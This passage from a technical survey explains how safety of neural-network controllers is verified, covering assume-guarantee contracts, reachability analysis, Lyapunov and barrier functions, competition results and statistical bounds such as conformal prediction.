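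Now suppose engineers know only that the network's output lies between −3 and 3. A network that always outputs −3 satisfies this guarantee. The controller then behaves as if the vehicle were far to the left and moves it 1.5 m to the right at every step. Even without wind, a vehicle that starts in the centre is 1.5 m right of centre after one step and 3 m after two.

No output range, however narrow, can prove this system safe on its own, because every range allows some constant output. A network that always outputs 0 satisfies any range that includes zero, but the controller would never steer, and a steady wind pushing the vehicle 0.3 m per step would take it past the limit on the seventh step. Any other constant output would move the vehicle sideways even faster if the wind blew in the direction of the steering. But an accuracy guarantee can be enough even if it allows an error of 1.4 m,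 more than two thirds of the distance from the centre to the limit.

### Deriving the requirement from the system

The accuracy guarantee is stricter than it needs to be. Working backwards from the 2 m limit, the next position is safe for every permitted disturbance exactly when

2p − 3.4 ≤ p̂ ≤ 2p + 3.4

| Actual position p | Safe estimates p̂ |
|---|---|
| 0 m | −3.4 to 3.4 m |
| 1 m | −1.4 to 5.4 m |
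| 2 m | 0.6 to 7.4 m |

Within 0.2 m of the centre, the range guarantee of −3 to 3 is enough for the next step, because every output in that range is safe. At 2 m to the right, the estimate can safely be too low by at most 1.4 m but too high by as much as 5.4 m, since an overestimate only makes the controller steer harder towards the centre.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) points out that perception components, such as the pedestrian detector mentioned earlier, often have no formal specification for a tool to check. It suggests specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead and deriving the component's requirements from that. Here, the system requirement "stay within 2 m of the centre" is easy to write down, and the condition on p̂ follows from it by algebra.

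This reply solves only part of the problem, because the derived condition relates the estimate to the vehicle's actual position, but the network receives a picture. Proving the condition still requires defining which pictures the camera could take at each position, in every kind of light and weather. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the set of inputs a network will meet in operation usually has no precise mathematical definition. The common substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples.

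### Contracts for regions of the input

Păsăreanu and colleagues used such regions in their 2018 proposal. Their example is an emergency braking system that must stop a vehicle within 3 seconds when a traffic light is red. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle is that the speed reaches zero within 3 seconds of the network outputting "red". To complete the proof, the network's contract has to be that it outputs "red" when the picture shows a red light.

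The network's contract comes from clustering training examples that are close together and have the same correct label. Each cluster defines a region with a centre and a radius. A verification tool then tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every input in the region. Even if the network gives some wrong labels there, the tool may be able to prove that it never gives a particular one, a property called *targeted safety*. For example, a car might still be safe if its network mistakes green for yellow, but not if it confuses green with red.

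They had already tried this on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, starting from 2,662,704 inputs with known labels. They proved 125 regions safe against every wrong label and another 52 against particular wrong labels. In one region, the network outputs the advisory "clear of conflict" for every input whose five scaled values differ from the centre's by at most 0.28 in total.

Unlike an output range, a region contract can prove that the network's answers are correct, provided that the correct label is the same throughout the region. But the system proof requires the network to classify every red light correctly, and the contracts cover only pictures inside the proved regions. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256^1,800,000 possible values, so regions around training pictures cover almost none of them. The researchers acknowledge that their proof is conditional and propose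 a fail-safe action for inputs outside the regions.

### The weakest assumption for TaxiNet

In the 2023 paper, Păsăreanu and colleagues instead started with the system, removed the network from it, and used a program to compute what any replacement would have to do to keep the system safe.

The case study is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and turns a camera picture into two numbers, the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its heading angle in degrees. Based on these numbers, the controller steers the aircraft straight, left or right. An industry partner supplied two safety properties: the aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line, and its heading within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

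The system scales TaxiNet's outputs so that they always lie within these limits. This scaling guarantees their range by construction, but the researchers point out that the aircraft can still leave the taxiway.

The researchers model the controller and the aircraft as a finite set of states with transitions between them. In the coarsest version, the position has three zones (left, centre and right) and so does the heading. They first check that the system is safe with perfect estimates, to find any faults that have nothing to do with perception. They then allow the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, and the program computes the assumption as follows:

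1. Mark every state in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far.
2. Work backwards. If a state can lead to an error before the network gives another estimate, mark that state too.
3. Forbid every estimate that leads to a marked state.
4. Keep all the sequences of positions and estimates that remain.

The result is the *weakest assumption*. The modelled system is safe if and only if the camera and network satisfy it. A developer can therefore use it as a requirement without ruling out any network that would be safe.

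The program also extracts simpler requirements from the assumption, one for each situation. If the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the centre line and pointing more than 11.66 degrees to the right, it must turn left at once. Three of the nine combinations of position and heading estimates make the controller do so: the correct one, one with the wrong position zone and one with the wrong heading zone. If the aircraft is in the right-hand zone but pointing straight, six of the nine are safe, because only a right turn would cause an error. If it is in the centre and pointing straight, all nine are safe for one step. As in the lane-keeping example, the required accuracy depends on how close the vehicle is to danger.

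The aircraft does not know its true position while taxiing, so the researchers also compute an assumption stated only in terms of the estimates. This assumption is stricter because it must forbid any sequence of estimates that could cause an error, given where the aircraft might actually be. It is also small enough to check during operation, as the researchers propose. At the coarsest level of detail, it has 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 position zones, the network has 303 possible outputs and the model has 92,709 states, but the assumption has only 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute on a laptop.

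The study proves the assume-guarantee rule's premise ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ but not ⟨true, M₂, A⟩. The researchers call the second proof infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. The study therefore establishes what would make TaxiNet safe enough but does not show that TaxiNet meets that standard.

The assumption also depends on the model of the aircraft. In this model, an aircraft that points straight and receives the command to go straight never drifts. The aircraft starts in the centre and continues in a straight line, so a network that always outputs "centre, straight" satisfies the estimates-only assumption. With a crosswind like the one in the lane-keeping example, the same network would let the aircraft drift off the taxiway. An assumption computed from a model with wind would have to exclude that network.

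### Vehicle: one requirement for both proofs

When a controller takes a few numbers as input instead of an image, tools can often prove both halves. But the tools use different languages, and the requirement that a verification tool checks may differ slightly from the one the system proof uses. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via dL* relied on people to join its two proofs on paper. Their framework, Vehicle, is meant to remove this step.

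An engineer writes the network's requirement once, in Vehicle's language. Vehicle translates it into a training objective, questions for the verification tool Marabou, and definitions for a theorem prover, another name for a proof assistant. If ψ is the requirement on the network N and Φ is the safety property of the whole system, the two things to prove are

ψ(N)

for every function f, if ψ(f) holds, then the system with f as its controller satisfies Φ

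Marabou proves the first, and a person proves the second in the theorem prover. The second proof doesn't use the network's weights, so it still holds if engineers retrain the network, as long as the retrained network also satisfies ψ.

Their main example is a car on a straight road with a crosswind. At each step, the wind speed changes by at most 1 unit, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The network receives the newest reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁, and its output is added to the car's sideways velocity. Whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, it must satisfy

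|N(x₀, x₁) − (x₁ − 2x₀)| < 1.25

This is an accuracy guarantee, with x₁ − 2x₀ as the correct output. If the sensor were perfect and the network followed the formula exactly, the effects of the car's earlier position and velocity would cancel, and its next distance from the centre would equal the latest change in the wind, which is at most 1. Sensor errors add at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the network's deviation adds less than 1.25, so the car stays within 3 units of the centre. Its next sensor reading is then at most 3.25 in size, which is inside the network's input set, so the same argument applies at every later step. The proof therefore covers unlimited time, even if the wind gradually builds up to any strength.

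Daggitt and colleagues completed this proof in four theorem provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. They also used Rocq to prove that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely, using differential equations to describe the device's behaviour. They believe this is the first such result for a continuous system in a general-purpose theorem prover.

The theorem prover relies on Marabou's result about the network without checking the proof. In Agda and Rocq, it reads a record of that result, and Vehicle checks the network file against a stored fingerprint to make sure the network hasn't changed since. An error in Vehicle or Marabou could therefore introduce a false statement into a proof whose other steps are all checked. The researchers consider a translation error unlikely because Vehicle's language is small. They also argue that putting the network inside the theorem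 prover is impractical, because earlier attempts had trouble scaling and supported only three kinds of operation, while the PyTorch format for networks has 3,500.

Marabou may be the bigger risk, because some verification tools have produced false proofs in competition. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a partial remedy in which Marabou outputs its proof and a separate program written in Imandra checks it. The checker is slower because it uses exact arithmetic.

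Cordeiro and colleagues also describe an *embedding gap* between the quantities that a system uses and the numbers that its network receives. Suppose the slope robot's software converts sensor voltages from 0–1 V to a scale from −1 to 1 for the network. If an engineer forgets the conversion and proves a property for network inputs from 0 to 1, the proof is valid but covers only voltages from 0.5 to 1 V, which leaves half of the robot's inputs without a guarantee. The researchers therefore divide the argument into a proof about the network, a proof that the network's property gives the right property after conversion, and a proof about the whole program. As of January 2025, Vehicle was the only attempt they knew of to support the second proof in a programming language.

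### Cutting a network into parts

Contracts can also join parts of a single network, which helps when the network is too large for a verification tool to handle at once. Duong, Shriver and colleagues do this with CoVeNN, a program they present in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025). If N₁ is the first part and N₂ the second, the rule is

if ⟨A, N₁, I⟩ and ⟨I, N₂, G⟩, then ⟨A, N₁ followed by N₂, G⟩

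The condition I is a contract between N₁ and N₂ that gives an interval for each number N₁ passes to N₂. The intervals must be wide enough to contain N₁'s outputs and narrow enough to prove that N₂ meets the requirement.

In the CoVeNN paper's example, two numbers pass from the first part of the network to the second. The first calculation gives intervals of −5 to 5 and −10 to 10, which are valid but too wide to prove the requirement for the second part. Sampling gives −2 to 2 and −4 to 4, which are too narrow because some permitted inputs produce values outside them. CoVeNN next tries −3 to 3 and −5 to 5. The verification tool cannot prove these, but the bounds it calculates in the attempt establish −4 to 4 and −7 to 7. The second part satisfies the requirement on those intervals, which completes the proof.

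This saves memory because the tool analyses only one part at a time. On a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT could handle image classifiers with up to nine residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them), but both ran out of memory at 12. CoVeNN cut a network with 36 blocks and 110 layers into three parts and proved 13 of its 20 properties.

The full test had seven networks with 20 properties each:

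| Method | Properties proved, out of 140 |
|---|---|
| CoVeNN using NeuralSAT | 95 |
| CoVeNN using α,β-CROWN | 59 |
| CoVeNN using NeuralSAT, without refining the intervals | 45 |
| NeuralSAT alone | 14 |
| α,β-CROWN alone | 11 |

Duong and colleagues chose networks that would be too large for existing tools, so the roughly sevenfold improvement does not apply to smaller ones. On classifiers with three, six and nine blocks, CoVeNN proved as many properties as NeuralSAT alone. Duong and colleagues also did not tune α,β-CROWN as its developers would, and several of its optimisations do not support one type of layer in the test networks. Between them, the methods proved 98 of the 140 properties and left 42 unproved.

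Some of these failures may come from the intervals themselves. Suppose we split the earlier two-input network, y = h₁ + h₂, after its hidden layer. The second part receives two numbers between 0 and 2, from which we can prove only that y is at most 4, although the true maximum is 2. Refining the intervals cannot help, because they are already exact. The contract would also need the joint limit h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2.

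Each of the 140 properties concerns small changes to a single input. CoVeNN can extend region contracts to deeper networks, but the braking system would still have no guarantee for a red light whose image falls outside the proved regions.

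## Proofs about networks that control physical systems

The crosswind proof in the previous section relied on a known condition on the network that keeps the car safe from each step to the next. Without such a condition, a tool can instead calculate every state the system could reach. Tran and Xiang (2020) point out in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* that these states depend on both the network and the physics, which form a *closed loop*: the controller's command changes the machine's state, and that state is the controller's next input.

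### Reachability over time

Reachability analysis begins with a set of possible starting states and repeats three steps:

1. Bound the network's output on the current set of states.
2. Push the states and outputs through the equations of motion, which gives a set containing every possible next state.
3. Check that set against the unsafe states. If they don't overlap, make it the current set and start again.

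Most machines move continuously, while the controller updates its command at intervals and holds it in between. The tool therefore has to bound the states between updates too, or it could miss a car that hits an obstacle between two safe positions.

The result is sound for as many steps as the tool has calculated, but errors can accumulate until the tool fails to prove that a safe system is safe. Take the lane-keeping vehicle again, without wind, and with a network that receives its distance p from the lane's centre and outputs a sideways movement u:

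u = 0.5·ReLU(−p) − 0.5·ReLU(p)

next p = p + u

This network always outputs −0.5p, so the distance halves at every step. Suppose the vehicle starts within 1 m of the centre and must stay within 2 m. Interval arithmetic puts u between −0.5 and 0.5, which is exactly right. Adding the intervals for p and u then gives a next position between −1.5 and 1.5, which is three times too wide, and the gap grows from there:

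| Step | True range of p | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 m | ±1 m |
| 1 | ±0.5 m | ±1.5 m |
| 2 | ±0.25 m | ±2.25 m |
| 10 | ±0.001 m | ±57.7 m |

The proof fails at the second step. As in the earlier examples, interval arithmetic combines extremes that cannot occur together, here a position 1 m to the right of the centre and the command for a position 1 m to the left. A tighter output range cannot fix this, because the range of u is already exact.

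Splitting the starting set into small pieces only delays the problem. Each piece still grows 50% wider at every step, so after 20 steps it is about 3,300 times its original width.

### Sets that keep the dependence

Describing each set by a formula in the starting position p₀ fixes this problem. Linear bounds on the network give u = −0.5p₀, so the next position is exactly p₀ − 0.5p₀ = 0.5p₀.

A real network is rarely so simple. Suppose the tool can prove only that u is within 0.1 of −0.5p. The position is then 0.5p₀ ± 0.1 after one step and 0.25p₀ ± 0.15 after two. The error term keeps growing but never exceeds 0.2, because the steering halves the earlier error along with the position at each step. If the system did not shrink earlier errors, the error term would grow by 0.1 at every step. In an unstable system it would grow even faster, because the earlier errors would grow too.

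Describing physical systems also requires nonlinear formulas. For example, a car's sideways movement depends on the sine of its heading. A *Taylor model* is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that bounds the remaining error. A *polynomial zonotope* uses polynomials to describe sets with curved edges.

Boxes can also lose the dependence between two state variables. For example, a system might rotate an upright square of states by 45 degrees at every step. If a tool draws an upright box around the result and rotates that box in the next step, each new box is 1.41 times as wide as the one before. After eight steps, the real square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

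A tool can also avoid intermediate boxes by treating several steps as one problem. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls this *symbolic* reachability, as opposed to *concrete* reachability, which calculates a new set after each step and starts the next step from it. Symbolic reachability is more precise, but the problem soon becomes large because every step adds another copy of the network. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the complexity of exact sets grows with the total number of unstable neurons over all the steps, which depends on the size of the starting set, the size of the network and the number of steps. The paper therefore limits the complexity and approximates some neurons more loosely.

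### What the tools can prove: ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify systems with continuous motion. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks in the category for neural controllers. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the physics, CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, and immrax uses intervals and many-sided shapes called polytopes. The times below are for runs that ended in a proof or a violation.

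| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Outcome | Run times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Proved by all four tools | 0.1–3.2 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight (TORA) | 4 | 5 or 20 s | All three controllers proved | 0.04–66 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 10 s | Proved by three tools | 7–11 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s | Slower descents proved, faster ones disproved | under 0.4 s |
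| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | Proved by three tools, disproved by immrax | 0.03–4.1 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | One controller proved, the other disproved | 0.4–825 s |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 2 s | Disproved by three tools | 2–7 s |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | Proved by three tools; immrax's result unclear | 0.9–7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Proved by two tools | 33 and 3,466 s |
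| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unsolved | – |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 6 s | Both controllers proved | 2–412 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart (CartPole) | 4 | 10 s | Proved only for a smaller starting set | 227 s |

On attitude control, the results table lists a violation for immrax, but the text describes a proof.

None of these networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, though tools can handle far larger networks when no physics is involved. Much of the difficulty seems to come from repeatedly alternating between the network and the physics. The CartPole controller updates every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds must bound the network's output and move the set of possible states forward 500 times. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the starting set to 40 per cent of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves under 3 per cent of its volume. JuliaReach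 could not prove the full quadrotor benchmark, but it succeeded with a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the volume.

The docking benchmark has simple physics, but its speed limit is a nonlinear function of the spacecraft's distance from its target. CORA's simulations looked stable, but the set of reachable states it calculated grew too large to be useful.

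On the navigation task, the training method greatly affected verification time. One of the two controllers was trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points, much as in certified training. CORA proved that controller safe in 2.3 seconds, but needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the other.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists NNV and the four tools from the previous year. The benchmarks and hardware were unchanged, so the two years are directly comparable. The four returning tools proved and disproved essentially the same cases, and the main improvement was speed. After its developers rewrote its Taylor-model software, JuliaReach took 14 minutes instead of 40 on the double pendulum and 66 seconds instead of 232 on one of the TORA cases.

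### Splitting a journey into sub-tasks

Even a perfect score in that competition would leave most of a car journey without a guarantee. One way to cover longer operation is to prove guarantees for short stretches that fit together. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) did this in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* for a simulated F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale racing car that has to get round a track without hitting the walls.

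The tracks consist of five kinds of segment: straights, left and right 90-degree turns, and left and right 120-degree turns. The car's controller isn't told which segment comes next and receives only 21 laser measurements of the distance to the nearest wall. One network steers through the straights and 90-degree turns, and another steers through the 120-degree turns. Other networks predict which kind of segment the car is in, and that prediction determines which controller is used.

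Each segment has a *precondition*, the set of states in which the car may enter, and a *postcondition*, the set in which it must leave. The proof has to show that:

- from every state in the precondition, the car reaches the postcondition without touching a wall;
- every state in the postcondition satisfies the precondition of any segment that could follow.

Together, these cover every track made from the five segments, in any order and of any length. They hold even when a prediction is wrong, because the analysis runs the whole controller, including the predictor, and so covers what the car does next.

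A program used simulated drives to find suitable conditions. The car enters each segment between 0.75 and 0.83 m from the left wall of a track 1.5 m wide, travelling at 2.4 m/s and heading within a quarter of a degree of straight ahead. To verify each turn, the researchers enlarged this region slightly, divided it into 1,000 pieces and ran a reachability tool, Verisig, on each piece. The average time per piece ranged from 5.8 to 12.2 hours depending on the turn, and some pieces took more than 60 hours. The four turns took about 36,500 hours of computing in total, spread over an 80-core machine.

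Only about 5 per cent of that time was spent propagating sets through the networks. The laser measurements caused much of the remaining work, because the analysis splits into separate cases whenever a beam could hit more than one wall. The delay between control updates also made the problem harder. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds, so the car may be up to 0.25 m into a new segment before it can switch. When the researchers ignored this delay, each turn needed only 20 pieces, at two to three hours each.

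Straights can have any length above a minimum, so no fixed number of steps covers them all. The researchers instead proved that, as the car moves forward, it keeps returning to a particular set of speeds, headings and positions across the track, and stays safe in between.

They also tried training a single network to drive one complete track, with up to 256 neurons per layer, but it never finished a lap safely. Dividing the driving into sub-tasks therefore made it easier to learn as well as to prove safe. But the guarantee applies only if the car starts within the range of positions assumed in the proof. The proof doesn't cover a car that enters 10 cm too far to the left, even if that car would get round safely.

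### One condition for all time

Some proofs avoid following the system over time by using a function that gives every state a number. A *Lyapunov function* V proves that a system settles at a target state, as in the adaptive controller's proof. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the conditions for a system that moves in steps:

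V(target) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other state x

V(next x) < V(x) for every x except the target

A *barrier function* B proves only that the system never becomes unsafe. It has to satisfy three conditions:

B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state

if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(next x) ≤ 0

The states with B(x) ≤ 0 form an invariant set, which usually has to exclude some states that look safe now. For example, a car 1.9 m from the lane's centre and moving outwards is within a 2 m limit, but it may be too late to stop it from crossing. In this case, the barrier has to combine position and speed.

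Checking either function is a range problem for a larger network. An engineer joins the controller, the equations of motion and V into one calculation:

F(x) = V(x) − V(next x)

A verification tool then tries to prove that F's lowest value is positive. For a barrier, it tries to prove that B(next x) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0. α,β-CROWN accepts such combined calculations directly and can process tens of thousands of subregions at once.

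In the lane example, V(p) = |p| works. It equals ReLU(p) + ReLU(−p), so V is also a small network, and F(p) = 0.5|p|. Even plain interval arithmetic can prove that F is positive if it works on small enough pieces. It succeeds on a piece from a to b whenever b is less than 1.5a, so eight pieces on each side of the centre cover distances from 0.1 to 2 m. The looseness does not accumulate as it does in step-by-step reachability, because the tool checks only one step ahead.

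The same calculation needs ever smaller pieces near the centre and never reaches it, because F is zero there. Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance. One of their examples requires

V(next x) − V(x) + 0.1·V(x) < 0.000001

As long as the state stays in the checked region, V falls to about 0.00001 or less. This proves that the system gets very close to its target, but not that it reaches it.

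A proof over a box of states covers only the starting states with V(x) ≤ c, for any c small enough that all such states lie inside the box. From other starting states in the box, the system could leave the box while V is still falling.

The proof still requires finding V or B. Li and colleagues describe training this function as a neural network alongside the controller. When the verification tool finds a state that breaks a condition, that state becomes a new training example. Ivanov and colleagues warn that finding such a function can be intractable when the system has many state variables and the controller has many weights, which is one reason they chose sub-tasks.

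### Karg and Lucia's controller

In *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, Karg and Lucia (2020) applied range analysis to the next state instead of to a Lyapunov function. Their network has one hidden layer of ten ReLU neurons and imitates model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. The system has two state variables, which must stay between −5 and 5, and one command, which must stay between −1 and 1.

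Two extra layers clamp the command to its limits:

s(u) = ReLU(2 − ReLU(1 − u)) − 1

This proves the range of the command, but not that the system is safe. The paper describes the system as a double integrator, a mass that moves freely along a line, but its matrices describe an undamped oscillator. Either system can exceed any bound on its state if commands within the proven range come at the wrong times.

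To prove that the state stays within its limits, Karg and Lucia took a ten-sided region of starting states. For each side, a mixed-integer program like Sherlock's calculated how far the system could move in that direction in one step. The program includes the equations of motion, so it pairs each state with the command for that state. The next state always lay inside the region, so the region is an invariant set, and a system that starts there stays within the limits for all time.

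They then proved that the system settles at its target. Close to the target, no neuron switches on or off, so the network is linear. They slightly adjusted the weights of its last layer to match a standard optimal controller there. Without this adjustment, the network left a small permanent error. They then used a larger program, with a copy of the network for each of six steps, to show that after six steps the system is always in a smaller region where the linear controller brings it to the target.

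The method gives an exact answer in each direction, but the test was very small. Six copies of even a ten-neuron network need at least 60 on/off variables. The equations of motion are also linear and include no disturbance.

### Guarantees without a time limit from differential dynamic logic

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) object in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that closed-loop tools usually give guarantees that cover only seconds of operation, while a cruise control system must be safe however long the trip lasts. Their method, VerSAILLE, reuses control engineers' existing proofs in *differential dynamic logic* (dL), a formal language for systems that mix program steps with continuous motion. Proofs in dL can cover unlimited time.

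Such a proof usually concerns a *control envelope*, a rule that permits many commands in each state. In the cruise control example, a car approaches another car driving at constant speed. The envelope always permits full braking and permits other accelerations only if they leave enough room to brake later.

Suppose the gap is 16 m, the car is closing at 10 m/s, it can brake at 5 m/s², and the controller acts every half second. Holding the speed uses 5 m and leaves 11 m. Braking from 10 m/s takes 10 m, so this is safe. Accelerating at 2 m/s² leaves 10.75 m and a closing speed of 11 m/s, from which braking takes 12.1 m, so the envelope forbids it. For a gap d, a closing speed v and an acceleration a, the rule is

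d > 0.5v + 0.125a + (v + 0.5a)²/10

At this gap and speed, the network may output at most about 0.87 m/s². This is a range guarantee whose limit changes with the input.

VerSAILLE works as follows:

1. A person proves in dL that every controller inside the envelope is safe for unlimited time, or takes such a proof from the literature.
2. A technique called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that relates each state to the commands it permits.
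3. A verification tool checks that the network satisfies this formula in every state of the envelope's invariant set. In the example, these are the states from which braking can still prevent a collision.
4. A general theorem then transfers the safety guarantee from the envelope to the network.

The third step is difficult because the formula contains squares and products, while most network verification tools accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, which splits the question into linear ones, passes them to an existing tool, and checks possible counterexamples exactly. Mosaic is sound and complete for networks made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks.

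They tested the method on cruise control, steering under uncertainty and aircraft collision avoidance. In the vertical collision-avoidance benchmark, they proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time and listed all counterexample regions in others. They report that approximation errors prevented existing closed-loop tools from giving such guarantees. However, VerSAILLE needs a suitable envelope, and they recommend it mainly for problems where the safe states and actions are already known from control theory.

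### When the model is wrong

The main objection to all these proofs is that they concern equations, which a real machine may not follow. The competition results show that a modelling choice can change the outcome. Three tools proved the single-pendulum property with a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds. Another tool, immrax, models the controller as updating continuously, and it found a starting state from which the pendulum reaches the safe range too late. Both results can be correct because they describe different systems.

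Results on the collision-avoidance benchmark depend on the model of the pilot. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that no near-collision occurs if the pilot always chooses the middle permitted acceleration. Both tools found a near-collision when the pilot always chose the worst permitted acceleration.

One reply is to prove safety for a range of models. Suppose the lane vehicle's steering is k times as strong as the designer believes and wind moves the vehicle by up to 0.3 m per step:

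next p = p − 0.5k·p + w, with |w| ≤ 0.3

The vehicle stays within 2 m of the centre for every k from 0.3 to 3.7, so this proof holds even if the estimate of the steering is very poor. A tool can treat k and w as extra inputs, each with its own interval. Wider intervals cover more real machines but make the reachable sets larger and the proof harder.

The bounds can be very narrow. For example, the unicycle benchmark limits the disturbance in the car's acceleration to 0.0001. JuliaReach's proof also assumes that this disturbance stays constant throughout the run, so it does not cover one that varies.

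Engineers can also check the model while the machine operates, using ModelPlex formulas that let a computer compare each measured change of state with the changes the proof allows. In the lane example, with steering as strong as the designer believes, software would predict the next position and raise an alarm if the measured one differed by more than 0.3 m. A gust that moves the vehicle by 0.6 m breaks the assumption, but even a vehicle at the edge of the safe region ends up at most 1.6 m from the centre, so the software has time to react. A gust that moves the vehicle by 1.5 m could push it past the limit before any check detects the change.

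## Statistical guarantees where no range can be proved

The closed-loop proofs above suit controllers that receive a few numbers, such as a position and a speed. When a network receives camera images, engineers usually cannot prove that its output is accurate, because no formula defines the set of images it could receive, such as "all images of this runway". The set of all possible images is easy to define, but most of them are random noise, for which there is no correct output.

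Engineers can still collect a sample of pictures, compare the network's outputs with the true values, and estimate how often the network will be wrong. This gives an accuracy guarantee that holds with a stated probability for inputs from the same source as the sample.

### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is

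(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a system has probability p of failing on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. So after 3/p trials without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials, and below one in a billion takes about 3 billion. Civil aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is about one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, which is more than 340,000 years of flying for one aircraft.

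A confidence of 95 per cent means that a system whose failure probability is p or more will pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. For 99.9 per cent confidence, the number of trials without a failure rises to 6.9/p. Allowing one failure at 95 per cent confidence requires about 4.7/p trials. If engineers retrain the network to fix a failure, they have a new network and must start counting trials again.

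The trials must also be independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 3 million frames in 28 hours, but neighbouring frames are almost identical, so those 28 hours contain far fewer than 3 million independent trials.

### Generalisation bounds

A *generalisation bound* limits a network's error rate on new inputs using its error rate on the training examples. Training picks a network because it does well on those examples, so the bound has to allow for that choice. If training chooses among H possible networks using n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

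true error rate ≤ training error rate + √(ln(H/δ) / 2n)

The formula assumes that the training examples and future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution.

For a network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each, H is 2^32,000. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, the extra term is about 0.105, so the true error rate may be 10.5 percentage points above the training error rate. For a network with a million weights, the extra term is over 3, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Researchers have found tighter bounds for some networks, but using a separate test set is simpler. The network is fixed before the test, so H is 1, and with 10,000 test pictures the extra term is 0.012.

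### Conformal prediction

An error rate does not show how large the errors are. *Conformal prediction* gives a limit on their size:

1. Take n pictures that played no part in training and for which the true value t is known.
2. Calculate the error |f(x) − t| for each picture and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Let q be the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α) in the list, rounded up to a whole number.

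For a new picture,

P(|f(x) − t| ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 pictures and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest error. The new picture's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 95 with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This requires the old and new pictures to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. The method assumes nothing about the network, but a small α requires many pictures. If α is one in a million, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list unless there are at least 999,999 pictures.

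The probability is also an average over all pictures, and the errors may be concentrated where they matter most. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) tested the taxiing network TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures. The network identified the aircraft's position zone correctly 84 per cent of the time in the centre of the taxiway, but only 25 per cent at the far left, where a mistake can take the aircraft off the edge.

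*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore calculates a separate q for each region of the system's states and uses these limits in a reachability analysis. For a simulated car that has to climb a hill, this gave much smaller reachable sets than methods with a separate limit for each time step. But using a different limit in each region makes the analysis branch. A later paper, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), merges some of the branches, which makes the analysis faster but less precise.

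### From one frame to a whole journey

The lane-keeping vehicle from the earlier example stays within 2 m of the centre if every estimate of its position is within 1.4 m of the truth. Suppose tests show that each estimate misses this limit with a probability of at most 0.0001. The *union bound* states that the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. Over 1,000 frames this gives

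1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1

so the vehicle stays in its lane for the whole journey with a probability of at least 0.9.

The union bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. If they were independent, the probability of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 0.095. If they always occurred together, so that all the estimates were bad on one journey in 10,000, the probability would be only 0.0001.

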